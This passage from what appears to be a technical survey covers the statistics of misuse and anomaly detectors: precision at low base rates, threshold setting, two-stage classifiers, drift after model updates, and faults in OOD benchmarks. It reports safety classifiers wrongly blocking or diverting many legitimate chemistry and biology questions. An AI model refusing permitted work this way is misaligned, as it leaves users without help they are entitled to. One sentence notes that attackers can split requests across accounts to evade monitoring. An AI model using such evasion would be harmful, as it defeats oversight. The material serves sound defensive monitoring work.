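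Suppose a share π of all inputs are anomalous, and a detector has recall R and false alarm rate F. Among N inputs it correctly flags NπR anomalies and wrongly flags N(1 − π)F normal inputs. Precision is therefore

$$\frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

Mahalanobis distance and a guard model together achieved about 45% recall at a 1% false alarm rate on MOOD. If 100 of a million conversations are bad, a monitor with those rates flags 45 of the bad ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so 0.45% of its 10,044 flags are correct.

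It's easier to see what matters if we divide correct flags by false alarms:

$$\frac{\text{correct flags}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{R}{F}.$$

Here the first factor is 1/9,999. For half of all flags to be correct, R/F must be 9,999, so even a detector that caught every bad conversation would need a false alarm rate F of about 0.01%. Recall R can rise at most from 0.45 to 1, whereas a stricter threshold can cut F a hundredfold.

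If the false alarm rate fell to 0.01% and recall stayed at 45%, the detector would raise 45 correct flags and 100 false alarms, a precision of 31%. But a stricter threshold also lowers recall, by an amount that depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose normal and bad conversations both have Gaussian scores with the same spread, and the means are far enough apart to give 45% recall at a 1% false alarm rate. That detector would look excellent in a paper, with an AUROC of 0.94.

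| False alarm rate | Recall | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 45 | 9,999 | 0.45% |
| 0.1% | 19% | 19 | 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 6% | 6 | 100 | 6% |

At the strictest threshold, 94 of the 100 bad conversations pass, and most flags are still wrong.

### What deployed classifiers report

The best-documented figures from deployed systems come from classifiers trained on labelled examples. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the AI company Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a trial on a month of live traffic to one of the company's models, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of those flags may have been correct, so the false alarm rate was at most about 0.05%. But if one query in 10,000 were bad, a million queries would contain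 100 bad ones and produce 500 flags, so precision could be no higher than 20%.

The paper compares the final system's 0.05% flag rate with 0.38% for an earlier version. This comparison overstates the progress, because a rebuilt version of the earlier design flagged only 0.073% of live traffic. Two intermediate designs flagged less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The final system's main advantages were lower cost and better resistance to jailbreaks.

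Other safeguards flag inputs much more often. When Anthropic released the language model Claude Fable 5 in 2026, its classifiers passed many questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to a less capable model. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic said this affected under 5% of sessions. A session can contain many messages, so this figure isn't directly comparable with a rate per query. It also includes sessions with questions that the company meant to divert.

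The false alarm rate can be far higher on specialist material. The first version of the weapons classifier, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a harder test written by experts. In *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5's accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when its safeguards diverted some of the questions. A chemist may therefore see false alarms often, even when most users of the same service never see one.

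### Uses for a flag that is probably wrong

A precision of 0.45% is too low to justify blocking every flagged conversation, but the flag is still informative because bad conversations are 45 times as common among flagged conversations as in the traffic as a whole. A reviewer can expect to find four or five bad conversations in a random sample of 1,000 flagged ones, but will probably find none in a random sample of 1,000 from all traffic.

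A second check that uses more compute can raise precision. Suppose it catches 90% of the bad conversations among the 10,044 flagged ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. About 40 correct flags and 100 false alarms remain, so precision rises from 0.45% to 29%, and the second check has to process only 1% of the traffic. This assumes that harmless conversations wrongly flagged by the first check are no more likely than other harmless ones to be flagged by the second. If both checks react to unusual wording, the gain will be smaller.

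Deployed systems already use this arrangement. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, a low-compute linear classifier reads the model's activations and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The final decision combines both scores. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Consulting a larger language model in about 8% of cases, when the first classifier was unsure, gave a lower error than using either one alone, though the error bars were wide.

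The second check can also discard correct flags. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) used language models to review alerts about network intrusions. In the best arrangement, the review cut false alarms from 13.3 to 3.3 a day and kept every attack the first stage had found. In several others, it lowered recall from 0.53 to between 0.30 and 0.41. An engineer should therefore measure recall after all the checks.

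Reviewers also need to know which flags to read first. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude assesses each conversation after replying and gives it a priority score for human review. At a 1% false alarm rate, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't include misuse that both missed.

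Scoring users instead of single conversations can help even more. Suppose a service flags a user when at least three of their last 20 conversations exceed the 1% threshold. If errors are independent, this rule flags 0.1% of harmless users and 99.9% of users whose conversations are all bad, because each bad conversation has a 45% chance of exceeding the threshold.

The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that false alarms are independent, because they tend to cluster on the same people. For example, the MOOD monitor that flagged nearly all harmless Swahili conversations would flag almost every user who writes in Swahili. An attacker can also spread requests over several accounts or hide a few bad ones among many harmless ones. Still, some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, and *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports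 on a product that looks for misuse across requests.

### Choosing the threshold

The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. In the Gaussian example, moving from a 0.01% to a 1% false alarm rate catches about 39 more bad conversations per million and adds about 9,900 false alarms. That is roughly 257 extra false alarms for each extra catch, so the looser threshold is better if missing one bad conversation does more harm than 257 false alarms. The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds to it. Running a second automatic check does very little harm, while refusing a medical question may harm the user a lot.

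Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that Fable 5's classifiers block anyway. It made this margin larger than for its previous models, accepting more false alarms to be more confident of catching harmful requests. At launch, the margin covered almost all of biology because the company judged that misuse could be catastrophic. A better classifier can reduce both missed detections and false alarms, whereas moving the threshold reduces one by increasing the other. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier later cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%.

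The engineer chooses a target false alarm rate, then sets the threshold using held-out normal inputs. With 1,000 inputs and a target of 1%, the threshold is near the tenth-highest score, as Shire and Kim point out, so it depends on about ten unusual inputs. In 95% of such samples, the actual false alarm rate will be between about 0.5% and 1.7%. With 5,000 inputs, the threshold is near the fiftieth-highest score, and the range narrows to about 0.7% to 1.3%.

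These ranges assume that the held-out inputs come from the same source as future traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, but they flagged 0.073% and 0.038% of live traffic. That error was harmless, but a detector can also flag more than its target rate, as SALLIE did on Gemma 3.

### How many samples a low rate requires

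Verifying a very low false alarm rate takes a lot of normal data. If the true rate is F, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent inputs is (1 − F)ⁿ. For this to be at most 5%, we need

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{-\ln(1-F)} \approx \frac{3}{F}.$$

To claim with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, an engineer needs about 3,000 normal inputs without a single false alarm. For 0.01%, the engineer needs about 30,000. A detector with a true rate of 0.005%, half that target, has only a 22% chance of producing no false alarms on 30,000 normal inputs. Estimating a rate to within about 20% takes around 100 false alarms, which at a rate of 0.01% requires about a million normal inputs.

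The inputs must also be independent. Thirty thousand messages from 50 people provide much less evidence than the same number from 30,000 people. And the inputs must really be normal, which becomes harder to ensure as the target rate approaches the base rate. If one conversation in 10,000 is bad, a random sample of 30,000 contains about three bad ones. These may be among the highest-scoring inputs, so someone has to read the flagged conversations before counting them as false alarms.

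### When traffic or the model changes

A threshold can stop working after the inputs or the model changes. Inputs can change because new users arrive, people start asking about a recent event, or the service adds document uploads. Kramár and colleagues found that classifiers trained on short inputs failed to generalise to long ones. One common design raised too many false alarms on long texts.

Replacing the model can have a larger effect. Shire and Kim replaced the language model with a newer version or a later stage of its training, while keeping their linear classifiers and thresholds fixed. In 18 comparisons with a target false alarm rate of 1%, the rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. The large fall followed an update from one version of Mistral's chat model to the next, and recall also dropped, from 73.8% to 36.5%.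 But AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058 in these comparisons.

AUROC stays almost the same because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose normal scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a threshold of 2.33 gives a false alarm rate of 1%. If an update raises all scores, normal and harmful, by 0.5, AUROC doesn't change, but the false alarm rate rises to 3.4%. If the standard deviation of the normal scores also grows to 1.2, the rate reaches 6.4%.

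The same calculation can check, with little compute, whether a model update has changed the false alarm rate. After each update, the engineer passes stored harmless prompts through the new model and compares the mean and standard deviation of their scores with the old values. In Shire and Kim's first set of updates, this estimate detected 91.8% of the cases in which the false alarm rate had doubled or halved, counting each tested layer separately, and correctly cleared 89.8% of the others. A check based on AUROC detected 1.9% of these changes. Choosing a new threshold from the stored prompts brought the average false alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target.

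These were linear classifiers, but a distance detector has the same problem, probably more severely, because its mean and covariance also come from the old model's activations. The engineer should recompute those as well as the threshold. Detecting a change in the traffic requires fresh samples, because stored prompts stay the same while users change. If the share of flagged traffic suddenly rises, the cause may be a new group of harmless users or a wave of attacks. Raising the threshold until the share returns to normal would be a mistake if the cause is attacks.

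### Normal objects in anomalous test sets

The numbers an engineer starts from may also be wrong, because several common benchmarks have faults. The simplest fault is that some of the "anomalous" images show objects from normal classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each test set that researchers use with ImageNet-1K as normal data. The table gives the share that showed an object from one of ImageNet-1K's thousand classes, leaving out unclear cases.

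| Test set | Images with a normal class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap comes from the labels. Places has a class called "hayfield", for example, and ImageNet has one called "hay". In other cases a picture happens to show an object from an ImageNet class, such as a zebra in a picture labelled "striped".

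Counting images with familiar objects as unfamiliar penalises good detectors. A perfect detector would flag every truly unfamiliar image in Species and pass 95% of the images with familiar objects, as the threshold requires. Because those images make up 57% of the dataset, its measured FPR95 would be 0.57 × 95%, or 54%. On SSB-hard, a detector that treated images with familiar objects like any other normal images could not exceed an AUROC of about 0.79. A weaker detector that misses an orange in the background and flags the picture is scored as correct. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the faulty images, the Mahalanobis distance improved more than softmax confidence did, so the fault had distorted the comparison between methods as well as the absolute scores.

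NINCO, a hand-checked replacement for older test sets, has 5,879 images in 64 classes. But the older sets remain in use, and version 1.5 of *OpenOOD* includes SSB-hard and Textures alongside NINCO.

### A trained class in the reference set

Balachandran's document test had the opposite fault, because its reference set included memos, which were supposed to be the anomalies. This lowered the scores of ordinary detectors as well as the one Balachandran was testing. Correcting it raised the AUROC of Balachandran's detector from 0.326 to 0.911, of plain Mahalanobis distance from 0.555 to 0.937, and of nearest neighbours from 0.634 to 0.924.

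A classifier trained with labels separated the leaked memos from the other documents perfectly, because the network had learned to recognise memos. Balachandran therefore proposed a test that treats a leak as likely when a supervised classifier is almost perfect but no unsupervised detector reaches an AUROC of 0.65. On image benchmarks built to check the test, it caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. It then flagged only one of 24 standard pairs of datasets, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which is a hard pair with no leak. Leaks therefore seem to be a greater risk for benchmarks that split a single dataset into normal and anomalous classes than for those that combine two datasets.

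### Recognising the dataset instead of the anomaly

A subtler fault affects detectors that learn from examples of anomalies. The usual safeguard, training on half of an OOD dataset and testing on the other half, prevents the detector from memorising individual images, but it can still learn what that dataset looks like. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured this effect by training each detector in two ways, once on half of the test dataset and once only on other OOD datasets. They used the same test images both times.

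The table gives average AUROC. The score in the first row has no tuned constants. It is the logarithm of the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class minus the logarithm of the variance of the distances to all classes.

| Detector | CIFAR-100, dataset seen | CIFAR-100, dataset held out | ImageNet, dataset seen | ImageNet, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fitting to anomalies | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.891 | 0.891 |
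| Linear fit on 13 summary scores | 0.852 | 0.804 | 0.921 | 0.902 |
| Linear fit on activations | 0.945 | 0.747 | 0.989 | 0.917 |

On CIFAR-100, the linear fit on activations seemed to be by far the best detector, but on an unseen dataset it did worse than the score that used no anomalies in training. On ImageNet, it kept about a quarter of its apparent gain.

For a linear detector, a simple formula explains the loss. Let Δ be the difference between the mean activation of the tested dataset and that of the normal data, measured in Mahalanobis units, and let θ be the angle between Δ and the average direction of the other OOD datasets. A detector that has seen the tested dataset can separate the means by the full length of Δ, while one trained on the others achieves only the part along their shared direction. The loss is

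$$\lVert\Delta\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta).$$

If the length is 3 and cos θ is 0.4, the separation falls from 3 to 1.2. If the scores are Gaussian with equal spread, this lowers AUROC from 0.98 to 0.80. Across 11 ImageNet networks, the formula's predicted ranking of losses had a correlation of 0.973 with the measured ranking.

Detectors' scores dropped most when they had information about which class an input was close to. If boats are common in one OOD dataset, a detector can score well on it by flagging anything near the class "ship", but this doesn't help it detect other kinds of anomalies. Sorting the class distances by size hides which class each belongs to, and this reduced the average drop on CIFAR-100 from 16.8 points to 6.8.

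Given this result, part of the advantage that Li and colleagues' oracle has over distance detectors may come from recognising the dataset. But the result doesn't mean that all tuning is a problem. Lee and Kang chose a single constant, the weight of the variance in MahaVar's score, both by the hold-out method and by using the separate OOD dataset that *OpenOOD* provides for validation. Performance on the test datasets was the same either way.
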